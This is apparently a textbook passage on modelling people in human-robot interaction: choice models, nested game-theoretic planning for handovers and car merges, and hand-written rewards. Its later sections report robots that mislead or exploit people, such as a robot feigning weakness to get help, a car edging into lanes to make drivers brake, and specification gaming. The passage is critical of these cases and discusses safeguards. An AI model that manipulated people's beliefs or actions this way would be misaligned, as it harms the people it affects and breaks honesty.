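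*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that combining the preferences of people who discount the future differently requires a reward that depends on history, not just the current state. Suppose a robot starts by giving two people equal weight, and one of them values each step half as much as the one before, while the other values all steps equally. Three steps later, the second person has eight times the weight of the first. A robot that forgets how much time has passed will go back to equal weights and abandon its own plan, so memory is again a workable fix.

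Adding up people's preferences may also be wrong when one person bears the danger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving priority, or even a veto, to the people a decision affects most. That seems right for the person whose face is nearest the mug the robot is carrying, even if many others are waiting for coffee.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that better mathematics for preferences would not be enough. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it doesn't include the person's reasons. If a person pushes the mug away from a laptop, they may be protecting the electronics or clearing space for their elbows. Only the first reason clearly applies to a phone on the table, so a robot that knows only the ranking has little basis for deciding whether to keep the mug away from the phone too.

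Some preferences are also poor guides to what a robot should do. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) claims that even coherent, locally legitimate preferences often lead societies towards collapse. That claim is sweeping, but the problem also arises in everyday cases. If a passenger consistently wants their car to tailgate, the car should still refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A good assistant, for example, leaves hard choices to the person it is helping and refuses to harm others.

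The same paper accepts that a single reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people will trade one value against another. It adds that a badly learned reward does limited damage if the system's reach is limited. Carrying a mug is also a narrow task, but the limited damage a robot arm does can still include a burn.

Rewards also have a practical advantage. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a language for expressing preferences and note that it is popular more because it is easy to compute with than because of how much it can express. A Markov reward adds up step by step, so a planner can solve a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. A complete list of a person's preferences between trajectories could express far more, but it would be enormous and would give almost no guidance in a new situation.

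Standards for a role must also reach the planner in a form it can use, which may well be a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people who rate a robot's behaviour are often judging how well it did a particular job rather than stating what they personally want. If experienced carers rated the dressing robot, the resulting reward could credit it for waiting while someone does up their own buttons.

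## Predicting what a person will do from their reward

To predict what a person will do from their reward function, a designer has to add an assumption about how people choose. Even a correct reward function isn't enough, because the person at the kitchen table may want the mug farther away and still not move. They may not have noticed it, or they may expect the robot's arm to turn in time.

Game theory offers one way to predict what a person will do. Each party's best plan depends on the other's, so the theory looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which neither party could raise its own return by changing only its own plan. Dragan rejects this as a model of people, partly because of the computation it requires. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as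 any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their result covers games whose payoffs fit in a table, whereas a person and a robot arm choose from a continuous range of motions at every moment.

A game can also have many equilibria. Suppose the arm can hand over the mug on either side of the laptop, and both sides are equally good as long as the robot and the person choose the same one. Each side is then an equilibrium. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that even a shared reward doesn't determine which side the two will pick if they can't signal to each other.

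Finally, people don't seem to make everyday decisions this way. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) uses 93,460 decisions that people made in simple games. Its models allow for players who follow each other's reasoning for only a limited number of steps, choose somewhat randomly and dislike risk.

### Four assumptions about how people choose

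Write U_R and U_H for the robot's and the person's whole plans, from now until the horizon, and argmax for the choice that gives the highest value. A *perfect collaborator* shares the robot's reward and carries out their half of the plan that is best for the two together:

(U_R, U_H) = argmax R_R(x, U_R, U_H), over both plans at once

The robot plans as if the person's arm were another arm that it could control. Suppose it hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. Taking the mug by its body causes the person 1 unit of discomfort, and twisting their wrist to place it on the shelf causes 6 more. Taking it by the handle causes 3 units at first, then 1 at the shelf. A perfect collaborator takes the handle, for a total of 4 instead of 7.

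A *short-sighted* person maximises the reward of the current step and ignores what follows:

u_H,ₜ = argmax r_H(xₜ, u_R,ₜ, u_H,ₜ), over the person's next action

This person takes the mug by its body, because 1 is less than 3, and then has more trouble putting it on the shelf. Dragan reports that people can be short-sighted in this way, choosing the most comfortable grip even when they will have to regrasp the mug to put it down.

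A person who *best-responds* takes the robot's plan as fixed and maximises their own return, which may differ from the robot's:

U_H = argmax R_H(x, U_R, U_H; θ_H), over the person's plan

In the plate-carrying game, suppose the person knows that the robot will bring one plate in the first round and none in the second. Their return is 1 if they bring no plates in the second round, 1.75 if they bring one and 2 if they bring two, so they bring two. Dragan also assumes, for driving, that the person knows the robot's plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues liken to reading the robot's mind. In one of the models by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the person responds only to the robot's last action, so they don't need to know its plan.

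A *noisily rational* person usually chooses well but sometimes doesn't. Roboticists often call this the Boltzmann model:

P(U_H) = exp(β R_H(U_H)) / Σ exp(β R_H(U′)), summed over every plan U′ the person could choose

The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person favours better plans. For the person deciding how many plates to bring, it gives these predictions:

| β | No plates (return 1) | One plate (1.75) | Two plates (2) |
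|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% | 77% |
| 20 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Small mistakes are more likely than large ones, which seems right for most people. But β has no meaning without the units of the reward, because multiplying every return by ten has the same effect on the predictions as multiplying β by ten.

A robot can also estimate β while it watches someone. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps probabilities over a person's goal and their β, and treats β as a measure of confidence in the model. If a pedestrian's path fits none of the goals the robot considers, low values of β become more probable and the forecast spreads out. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) similarly estimates how many steps ahead a person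 reasons about their partner, and gradually discounts old observations. This second method has so far been tried only in simulation.

### Near-copies of the same option

The noisy-choice formula has a well-known flaw. If the left and right routes around an obstacle are equally good, it gives each a probability of 1/2. If a near-copy of the right-hand route is added, each of the three gets 1/3, so the predicted probability of going right rises to 2/3 even though nothing about the person or the obstacle has changed.

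This matters more for a robot arm than for the short lists of distinct options that the formula's inventors had in mind, because an arm's possible motions form a continuum. If the mug can pass through a narrow gap by the cabinet or across the open side of the table, the formula favours the open route simply because it has far more variants.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, repair this by dividing each option's weight by the number of options like it:

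P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summed over every trajectory ξ′ on the list

Here ξ is a trajectory, and s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. We can scale s so that it is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. If the two right-hand routes are identical, each has a total similarity of 2, including its similarity to itself. Each route's weight is therefore halved, and the left route's probability returns to 1/2. If their similarity is 0.5, the left route's probability is 3/7, or about 0.43.

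Bobu and colleagues tested the repair with an online task in which people chose a route across a grid. Among people who saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 per cent went left. Of another 37 people, who saw the same left route and three similar ones on the right, 41 per cent went left. For this second group, the noisy-choice formula predicted 23 per cent and the repaired formula predicted 47.5 per cent. Only the noisy-choice prediction differed from the result by a statistically significant amount.

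For that test, Bobu and colleagues treated the three right-hand routes as identical. A similarity of about two-thirds would have matched the observed 41 per cent, although 37 people are too few to establish that figure. The correction also depends on knowing which features people use to judge similarity. If someone sees a route past the window as quite different from one past the stove, a robot that measures only length and clearance will wrongly treat them as similar.

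### Choices under risk

Whatever the value of β, the formula never predicts that most people will choose the option with the lower expected return. At β = 0, it gives every option the same probability, and at any higher value it favours the one with the higher expected return. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) found situations where most people did choose the option with the lower expected return.

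In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people built the stable tower.

Kwon and colleagues kept the noisy-choice formula but used cumulative prospect theory to change the returns that went into it. This model of risky choice, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work, shrinks large gains relative to small ones, can make losses count for more than gains, and overweights small probabilities. Suppose a person values points by their square root and takes the probabilities at face value. The stable tower is then worth √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one 0.2 × √105, or about 2, so the formula correctly gives the stable tower the higher probability of being chosen.

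In a second study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red and accelerating had the higher expected return. But when the expected returns were far apart, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time, so an ordinary noisily rational model may be good enough when one option is clearly better.

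The risk-aware model fitted both sets of choices better, but it has more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they used to fit them. Their test with ten people and a real arm is better evidence. With the noisily rational model, the arm reached for cups that suited the unstable tower, while people built the stable one in 75 per cent of trials, so the arm and the person often reached for the same cup. With the risk-aware model, teams finished faster and the arm moved less.

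These results don't prove that the builders misjudged the risk. The two towers differed by one point on average, and some people may have preferred a tower that stayed up. A designer could then get the same prediction by adding a reward for staying up. Either way, the robot needs the odds and payoffs that the person has in mind, and these are easier to work out when the task is stacking cups than when it is working in a kitchen.

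### A routing study with three robots

Predictions can be useful even when they are wrong. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) recruited 234 people to work with virtual robots in a web browser and analysed the results of 196. Each screen showed five or six tasks in different places. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, but others needed both at once. The person clicked on a task and their avatar travelled to it, while the robot chose its own tasks. Their shared objective was to finish all the tasks as quickly as possible.

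All three kinds of robot computed the best joint plan, treating the person as a perfect collaborator, but they revised it at different times. The *fixed* robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. The *reactive* robot replanned whenever the person arrived at a task. The *predictive* robot replanned while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's destination as soon as they clicked. For the rest, it inferred the destination from the avatar's curved path using the noisy-choice formula. At each step, it multiplied its probability for each task by exp(βV), where V increases as the person gets closer to that task, and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. It took the most probable task as the destination and assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan from there.

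| Comparison | Time to finish | Solo tasks done by the robot, out of 39 | Rating on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against fixed | 0.52 s faster | 1.2 more | 0.72 higher |
| Predictive (knows the destination) against reactive | 0.69 s faster | 2.3 more | 1.44 higher |
| Predictive (infers the destination) against reactive | 0.47 s faster | 4.0 more | 0.91 higher |

The robot that had to infer a person's destination was wrong about 27 per cent of the time, yet it kept much of the advantage of the robot that was given the destination, which surprised Liu and colleagues. Assuming that people would act as perfect collaborators also did little harm. Liu and colleagues credit quick replanning, since the robot adapted whenever someone departed from the best joint plan. Replanning may also have limited the harm from wrong guesses about destinations, because the robot could correct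 them at the next step.

The predictive robot did more solo tasks than the robot that was given the person's goal, possibly because a wrong guess sometimes sent it to do something else. So a robot that does more of the work isn't necessarily predicting better. The time savings were fractions of a second on short tasks, and Liu and colleagues had picked layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently. But people noticed the difference, and their preference for the predictive robot grew with experience.

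In a physical task, a wrong guess may take longer to correct and have worse consequences. A robot arm that has started to move a mug towards the wrong side of the table can't reverse instantly, and it may startle the person before it does.

### Whether to model a reward at all

For tasks where a person and a robot move something together, *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026) favours models in which people's movements optimise an objective, such as accuracy at the end of a reach weighed against effort. It argues that these models are easier to interpret and should generalise better than models that learn to predict people directly from recordings, without inferring what they want.

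Swamy and colleagues tested the question in their driving simulation. The robot car starts in the middle lane, with trucks blocking the centre and right lanes ahead, and the human driver is behind it in the middle or left lane. To do well, the robot has to merge left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. The comparison covered three ways of learning to do this:

- A *reward-based* model assumes that the driver best-responds to the robot's plan, and learns the weights in the driver's reward.
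- A *black-box* model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from the recent motion of both cars and the robot's plan. The robot then plans with those predictions.
- A *model-free* method makes no predictions. It learns the robot's own policy by trial and error.

Swamy and colleagues first trained the reward-based and black-box models on a human driving alone, so neither model had data on how people react to other cars. The robot using the reward-based model still merged in front of the human from the start, because the model already had a feature for avoiding collisions, which implied that the driver would brake. The robot using the black-box model had no such basis for predicting a reaction, so it let the human pass and merged behind.

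Letting the black-box robot collect more data didn't fix this, because it never tried to merge in front of a driver, so its data never showed one making room. It matched the reward-based model only after Swamy and colleagues gave it recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free method needed several orders of magnitude more data than either and still did worse.

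This test favoured the reward-based model, because the simulated driver matched the model's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tested drivers that broke those assumptions, changing both what the driver cared about and how it planned. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one swerved whenever the robot angled slightly towards its lane, and one planned only a single step ahead. The reward-based robot still did better with little data in every case. With enough data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but never did better.

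That doesn't mean the reward-based predictions were better. Some of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging easy, and some wrong predictions happened to help, as with the driver who tried to stay in front of the robot. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot had to get a driver ahead of it to move aside, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to eventually do better in most tasks, given enough data of the right kind.

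The reward-based model also tended to transfer better. When Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the black-box model predicted poorly for several drivers who behaved unlike anything in the training data. This supports modelling an objective, though the test used only simulated drivers on one stretch of road.

Some recent robots learn to help without an explicit model of the person. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions. For each assembly task, they used 100 demonstrations in which one person did the assembly and another steered the robot by remote control. The operator worked out what their partner needed, and the network learned to copy the resulting motions.

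In one task, the robot had to see whether someone was working on the back or the seat of a small chair and hand over the right screwdriver and bolts. A model called π0.5, which had already learned general manipulation skills, completed every step in all ten runs at normal speed. A smaller model without that earlier training finished half its runs because it had learned only one order of assembly.

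The main problem was timing. The network outputs motion in chunks of 16 steps, about 1.6 seconds in the training data. A chunk that begins while the robot is waiting may end after the handover has started, so the robot learns to move towards a person who has given no sign of being ready. A robot that executed whole chunks handed over the object too early 2.8 times on average while someone sat idle in front of it for five minutes.

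Xu and colleagues reduced this by having the robot generate 16 possible chunks and favour those that stayed close to where it had waited in the demonstrations. They also added a pull towards those waiting positions. With both changes, the robot made no early handovers in eight trials. The score that ranks the chunks is a small hand-written reward, but it applies to the robot's motion and doesn't describe what the person wants.

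Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot, one that replanned every 4 steps and one that replanned every 12 and used the correction for early handovers. Everyone finished the task with both versions. The 12-step version was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it, but it bumped people's hands an average of 0.5 times per session, compared with 0.06 for the other. Both versions scored below average for usability, perhaps because the robot needed resetting about once per session.

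These results show that a robot can give useful help in a fixed task without anyone writing down or inferring what the person wants. They don't show whether this works better than using a reward-based model of the person, because Xu and colleagues didn't compare the two. The robot needed the most data to learn the part that involved people. After 20 demonstrations of the radio task, it made no errors in handling objects on its own, but it needed up to 60 to learn handovers reliably.

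Most of the bumped hands belonged to people who reached higher than the demonstrators had, near the edge of the cameras' view. A planner with an explicit penalty for hitting hands could apply that penalty at any height where the cameras could see the hand.

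## Computing the robot's best response

A model of how people choose lets a robot predict what someone would do in response to each plan it could carry out. Write U_H*(U_R) for the predicted response to the robot's plan U_R. The robot then looks for the plan with the highest return, given the response that this plan would bring about:

U_R* = argmax R_R(x, U_R, U_H*(U_R)), over the robot's plans

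This problem is *nested* because finding U_H* is usually an optimisation in itself, and the robot has to repeat it for every plan it considers. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or *Stackelberg* game, because the robot commits to a plan and the person then does what is best for them given that plan. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses this formulation to avoid an infinite regress in which the car reasons about a driver who is reasoning about the car, and so on.

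Dragan compares the person to the unpowered part of an *underactuated* machine, such as the load hanging from a crane. The load has no motor, but the crane can still place it accurately by moving the cable. A robot that forecasts a person's motion once and then plans around it has an easier problem, but it misses every plan that works only because the person reacts.

### A handover with two grips

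Suppose a robot hands someone a jug to put on a shelf. The robot can hold the jug in two ways, and the person can take it by the handle or the rim. Each entry in the table is the sum of the discomfort of taking the jug and the discomfort of placing it. The robot's return is the negative of this sum.

| Robot's grip | Person takes the handle | Person takes the rim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
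| B | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Grip A offers the same choice as the mug in the earlier example, so a perfect collaborator ends up with a total of 4 and a short-sighted person with 7. With grip B, the short-sighted person takes the rim, because 2 is less than 3, and ends up with a total of 5. The robot should therefore use grip B for this person, although the best outcome in the table requires grip A.

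Grip B is still better if the person chooses noisily. With a rationality parameter of 1 applied to the discomfort of taking the jug, they take the handle 88 per cent of the time under grip A and the rim 73 per cent of the time under grip B. The expected totals are 6.64 for A and 5.27 for B. If the person chose at random, both grips would average 5.5, so B's advantage comes entirely from the predictable part of the person's behaviour.

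The robot may not know whether this person thinks ahead. Someone who does will take the rim either way, for a total of 4 with grip A and 5 with grip B. If p is the probability that the person thinks ahead, the total averages 7 − 3p with grip A and is always 5 with grip B. Grip A therefore has the lower average only if p is more than two-thirds. A robot that can speak might do better by using grip A and suggesting the rim. The formula can also produce that plan, as long as the robot's actions include speech and the model predicts how people respond to advice.

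Bestick and others tested this idea with real handovers in 2016. As Dragan describes the study, people took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal. The robot used the shared ergonomic reward described earlier and assumed that people would be short-sighted, thinking only about the handover. Its planner searched for ways of holding the object that made the short-sighted choice as close as possible to the best choice for the whole task. People who thought only about the handover then had a high ergonomic reward at the goal as well.

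Dragan doesn't give the size of the improvement. The researchers also wrote the cost formula by hand, so a lower cost doesn't guarantee a more comfortable arm.

A real object offers many more than two grasps. In their later work on learning people's preferences, Bestick and colleagues used a program to list a finite set of grasps and compute the arm postures that would let the person reach each one. The robot's own grip and the position of the object determine which postures are on the list, so the robot can influence the person by making some grasps hard or impossible to reach. Because the list is finite, the program can score every option and doesn't need a more sophisticated search.

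### Searching through continuous motions

Two cars on a motorway can't use a list like this, because each driver chooses a steering angle and an acceleration at every moment. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, instead improves a trial plan in small steps, moving each time in the direction that raises the robot's return. That direction is the gradient:

dR_R/dU_R = ∂R_R/∂U_R + (∂R_R/∂U_H)(∂U_H*/∂U_R)

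The term ∂R_R/∂U_R is how changing the robot's plan affects its reward if the person's actions stay the same. The product is how the person's reaction to that change affects the robot's reward.

The difficult part is ∂U_H*/∂U_R, which says how the person's best response shifts when the robot's plan changes slightly. No formula for U_H* is available to differentiate, so Sadigh uses *implicit differentiation*. At the person's best response, no small change of their own would raise their return, so ∂R_H/∂U_H = 0. This must remain true as the robot's plan changes, which gives:

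∂U_H*/∂U_R = −[∂²R_H/∂U_H²]⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂U_H∂U_R

The program can then solve the person's problem once for each trial plan, without solving it again for every small variation on that plan.

A merge with one number per driver shows how this works. Suppose a robot car moves a metres into the gap in front of a human driver, who slows down and so gives back h metres. Let the returns be:

R_H = −(a − h)² − h²

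R_R = a − (a − h)²

The driver dislikes both losing space and slowing down. The robot car gains by moving ahead but is penalised for being close to the driver. Here ∂²R_H/∂h² is −4 and ∂²R_H/∂h∂a is 2, so the formula gives a slope of 1/2. The driver drops back half a metre for every metre the car takes, or h = a/2.

| How the car chooses a | a | h | Car's return | Driver's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
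| Assumes that the driver won't react | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Anticipates the driver's reaction | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the car treats the driver's slowing as fixed and chooses the best a in response. A car that leads also accounts for the extra room the driver will make if the car pushes further in, so it takes twice as much space.

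The complete procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a trial plan for the robot.
2. Solve for the person's best response to it.
3. Compute the gradient and adjust the plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the return stops rising.
5. Carry out only the first action of the plan.
6. Observe what the person actually did, and start again from the new state.

For step 3, Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of the return to choose better updates. The loop runs in close to real time. The last step also limits the damage from a wrong prediction, as quick replanning did in the routing study by Liu and colleagues.

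### What the shortcuts cost

A gradient search finds a local optimum, which may not be the best plan overall. Merging in front of a driver and merging behind can both be local optima, separated by plans that cause a collision. If the search starts with a plan to merge behind, it may never reach the plan to merge in front. Starting from several plans helps, but each one takes computing time. The gradient also doesn't capture sudden changes in what the person does. In the jug handover, the person takes the handle if the robot uses grip A and the rim if it uses grip B, but small adjustments to grip A would not reveal this change.

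The planner also has a horizon of only a few seconds. A car that must slow down before overtaking may stay behind a truck indefinitely, because the benefit comes after the horizon. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) addresses this by first estimating the best long-run outcome the car could reach from each state. The short-range planner adds this estimate to the return at the end of its horizon, much as a chess program scores the position where its search stops.

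The person's best response, as defined here, depends on the robot's whole plan, which the person can't see. Sadigh first assumes only that drivers extrapolate from what the car has done so far. To keep the problem solvable, she then sets the driver's prediction equal to the car's true plan, arguing that drivers can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. A longer horizon would therefore improve the car's planning but make the model of the driver less believable. The hierarchical planner relaxes the assumption that the driver knows the car's plan by letting the driver respond at each step to the car's current action.

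*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies people who must learn the robot's policy from experience. In its experiment, participants met an autonomous car repeatedly and estimated before each meeting how likely it was to stop. What the car does in one meeting affects what drivers expect in later ones, so a policy that would be slightly worse if everyone knew it may be the better choice if drivers can learn it faster.

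Nesting also adds computation, as the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024), a paper on protecting a car's right of way, avoids the inner search by using a model of the other driver that has an exact solution. The driver's reaction is a matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the car's command, plus constants. This is a larger version of h = a/2, with parameters for the individual's driving style. But exact solutions of this kind need a reward made of squares and products, which rules out a bell-shaped penalty for being near another car, like the one in Swamy and colleagues' driver model.

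*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead computes an equilibrium in which no car leads. "Generalised" means that each car's choices also limit which choices the others have, since two cars can't occupy the same place. According to research the paper cites, human drivers expect autonomous cars to behave predictably and in ways they can recognise. A car that always assumes it leads could easily fail to do this. If two such cars met at a merge, each would move in and expect the other to brake.

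### The driving experiments

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues applied the nested method to simulated cars in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). They learned the human driver's reward from recordings of one person driving among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes. The reward was a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the robot car.

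Sadigh and colleagues show the effect of the model in a lane change. The robot car merges behind the human driver when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead when it predicts that the driver will brake in response.

The researchers also rewarded the car for affecting the driver in particular ways. The car moved in front of the driver to slow them down, and straddled two lanes to make them change into the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the driver to cross first, as described earlier. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

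Ten licensed drivers then drove against the car in a simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered only avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the other condition, it also included the desired effect on the human driver. Sadigh gives the results:

| Effect added to the car's reward | What the human drivers did, compared with the control condition | Test |
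|---|---|---|
| Driver goes slower | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Moved further to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses first | Crossed first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The effects were far too consistent to be chance, but they came from repeated measurements of only ten people, in a simulator where crashes are harmless. The drivers slowed down when the car merged in front of them, but their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly.

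The two conditions differed in what the car was rewarded for, so this comparison shows that the car could influence people in a chosen direction, but not whether that makes it a better car. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the longer journal version, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that a car using the nested method was also more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. That result is more useful to a passenger, though the efficiency measured is still the car's.

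A robot that relies on people to react is dangerous when they don't. In a further study with eight drivers, who were either paying attention or playing a game on a phone, the car tested their reactions, for example by edging into their lane. Sadigh reports that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car and even collided with it. She says the car's ordinary reward, which traded safety against progress, was not enough to prevent this. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) shows a car that gives up the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted.

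Traffic with several human drivers is harder still. Sadigh notes that it isn't clear how to even formulate the problem when the drivers are all reacting to each other. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* simplifies the problem by having each autonomous car consider its influence on one human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed.

Recent tests cover many more situations, but not necessarily more kinds of driver. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) ran 500 simulated lane merges and 500 simulated crossings of an intersection without signals, with random starting positions and speeds. The car planned 4 seconds ahead for merges and 6 for intersections. The simulated human drivers computed best responses and reacted predictably to the car's probing, so the tests can expose problems in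 the planner but not show how it would cope with someone who ignores the car.

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured how the human drivers felt about the encounter. In a virtual-reality driving simulator, people met a car that always yielded, one that never yielded, and one that responded to them in ways familiar from ordinary traffic. They had a better experience with the responsive car. This is a good argument for cars that react to people, but a weaker one for cars that plan to influence them, because a car can be responsive without pushing into a gap to make someone brake.

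### When anticipating people becomes exploiting them

The nested formula uses the person's reward only to predict what they will do, so the robot's best response can lower the person's return. In the merging example, a car that goes 2 metres into the gap instead of 1 gains 0.25, and the driver loses 1.5. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly manipulate the human driver. The designers there choose rewards for a public purpose, to make traffic use the road more efficiently, but the manipulation can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

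People who trust a robot are easier to exploit. In Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying game, the true multiplier in the robot's carrying penalty is 0.2, and the robot gets help by bringing only one plate. An honest robot would bring a single plate only if the multiplier were at least 1/3, so a trusting person who sees one plate infers a multiplier of at least 1/3 and helps.

A wary person realises that a robot with a lower multiplier might also bring one plate, just to get help. If this person already thinks that carrying is probably easy for the robot, seeing it bring one plate won't change their mind, so the robot's best plan is to carry all four plates itself. But the trick still works on a wary person who starts out thinking that any multiplier from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, so wariness helps only people who already have some idea of what the robot finds hard.

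Misleading someone doesn't always leave them worse off. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal, with each penalised for their own effort and for any distance left at the end. The robot that exploited trust began by pulling the table the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot's reward put little weight on the goal, and took over most of the work. Both ended up with lower penalties than when the robot acted as if the person already knew its reward, or when it assumed it could make the person believe anything.

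The simulated person initially underestimated how heavily the robot's reward function penalised effort, so pulling the table away partly corrected a mistake. When simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull could waste effort and do worse than both alternatives.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. The robot aimed to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved. It always helped in one condition, while in the other it followed a simple rule based on the trust model and unbalanced the pendulum at the start.

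People did more of the work when the robot unbalanced the pendulum, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, although that was still one of its aims. Yet they rated their understanding of the robot about the same in both conditions, at 5.45 and 5.05. So designers can't count on people to notice when a robot is misleading them.

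Losey and Sadigh see this as a remedy for relying on robots too much, particularly in rehabilitation, and they don't propose a safeguard against exploitation. More effort may well be good for a patient relearning to use an arm, but a therapist can explain that the robot will help less today, and the patient can agree to it. Losey and Sadigh didn't test whether people would get just as involved if they were told that the robot would help less.

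One safeguard is to include the person's return in the robot's objective. In the merging example, the car would then maximise R_R + λR_H, where λ is the weight on the driver's return. With λ = 0.5, the car goes 1 metre into the gap instead of 2. With λ = 1, it goes two-thirds of a metre, and the driver's loss falls from 2 to about 0.22, while the car's return falls from 1 to about 0.56. The car still anticipates the driver's reaction, but its objective now includes the driver's loss from braking. However, someone has to choose λ, and the driver has no say in that choice.

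The handover robot avoids this conflict because its reward is the person's own comfort, so any influence it has should benefit them, as long as the formula for comfort is right.

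## Writing the reward by hand and testing it

A planner maximises the formula its designer supplies, called the *written reward*, so a mistake in that formula becomes a mistake in the robot's behaviour. The *true reward* would capture what people want. A robot can score well on the written reward but badly on the true one, which DeepMind (2020) calls specification gaming and attributes to a wrong description of the task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm.

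*RDA* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that has to deliver a package. With one human-written reward, the robot reached the package but never finished the delivery. With another, it kicked or threw the package instead of pushing it smoothly, and a reward written by a language model had the same fault.

### What the formula has to cover

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists outcomes that matter on a car journey, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. The designer has to measure each outcome and combine the measurements into a single number. How much each outcome should count depends on who runs the car and on the region's driving culture.

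Even an obvious feature can fail to reflect human preferences. If the designer measures progress as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. The problem is worse in assistive care, where a robot that leaves a jumper halfway over someone's head would also score 0.5.

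No sensor directly measures comfort, pain or startle. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than they would like. The car stops safely, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the danger. A record of collisions would not capture this. The designer could ask passengers to rate each ride, but their reports may be biased and constant surveys are a nuisance. Knox and colleagues wonder whether observing if people use the service again would be better. That might work for taxis, but someone who depends on a single care robot can't easily switch to another.

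The ergonomic cost for handovers has a similar gap, because it doesn't account for a shoulder that hurts more today than yesterday unless someone changes the weights. The right weights also vary between people and situations, such as how full the mug is.

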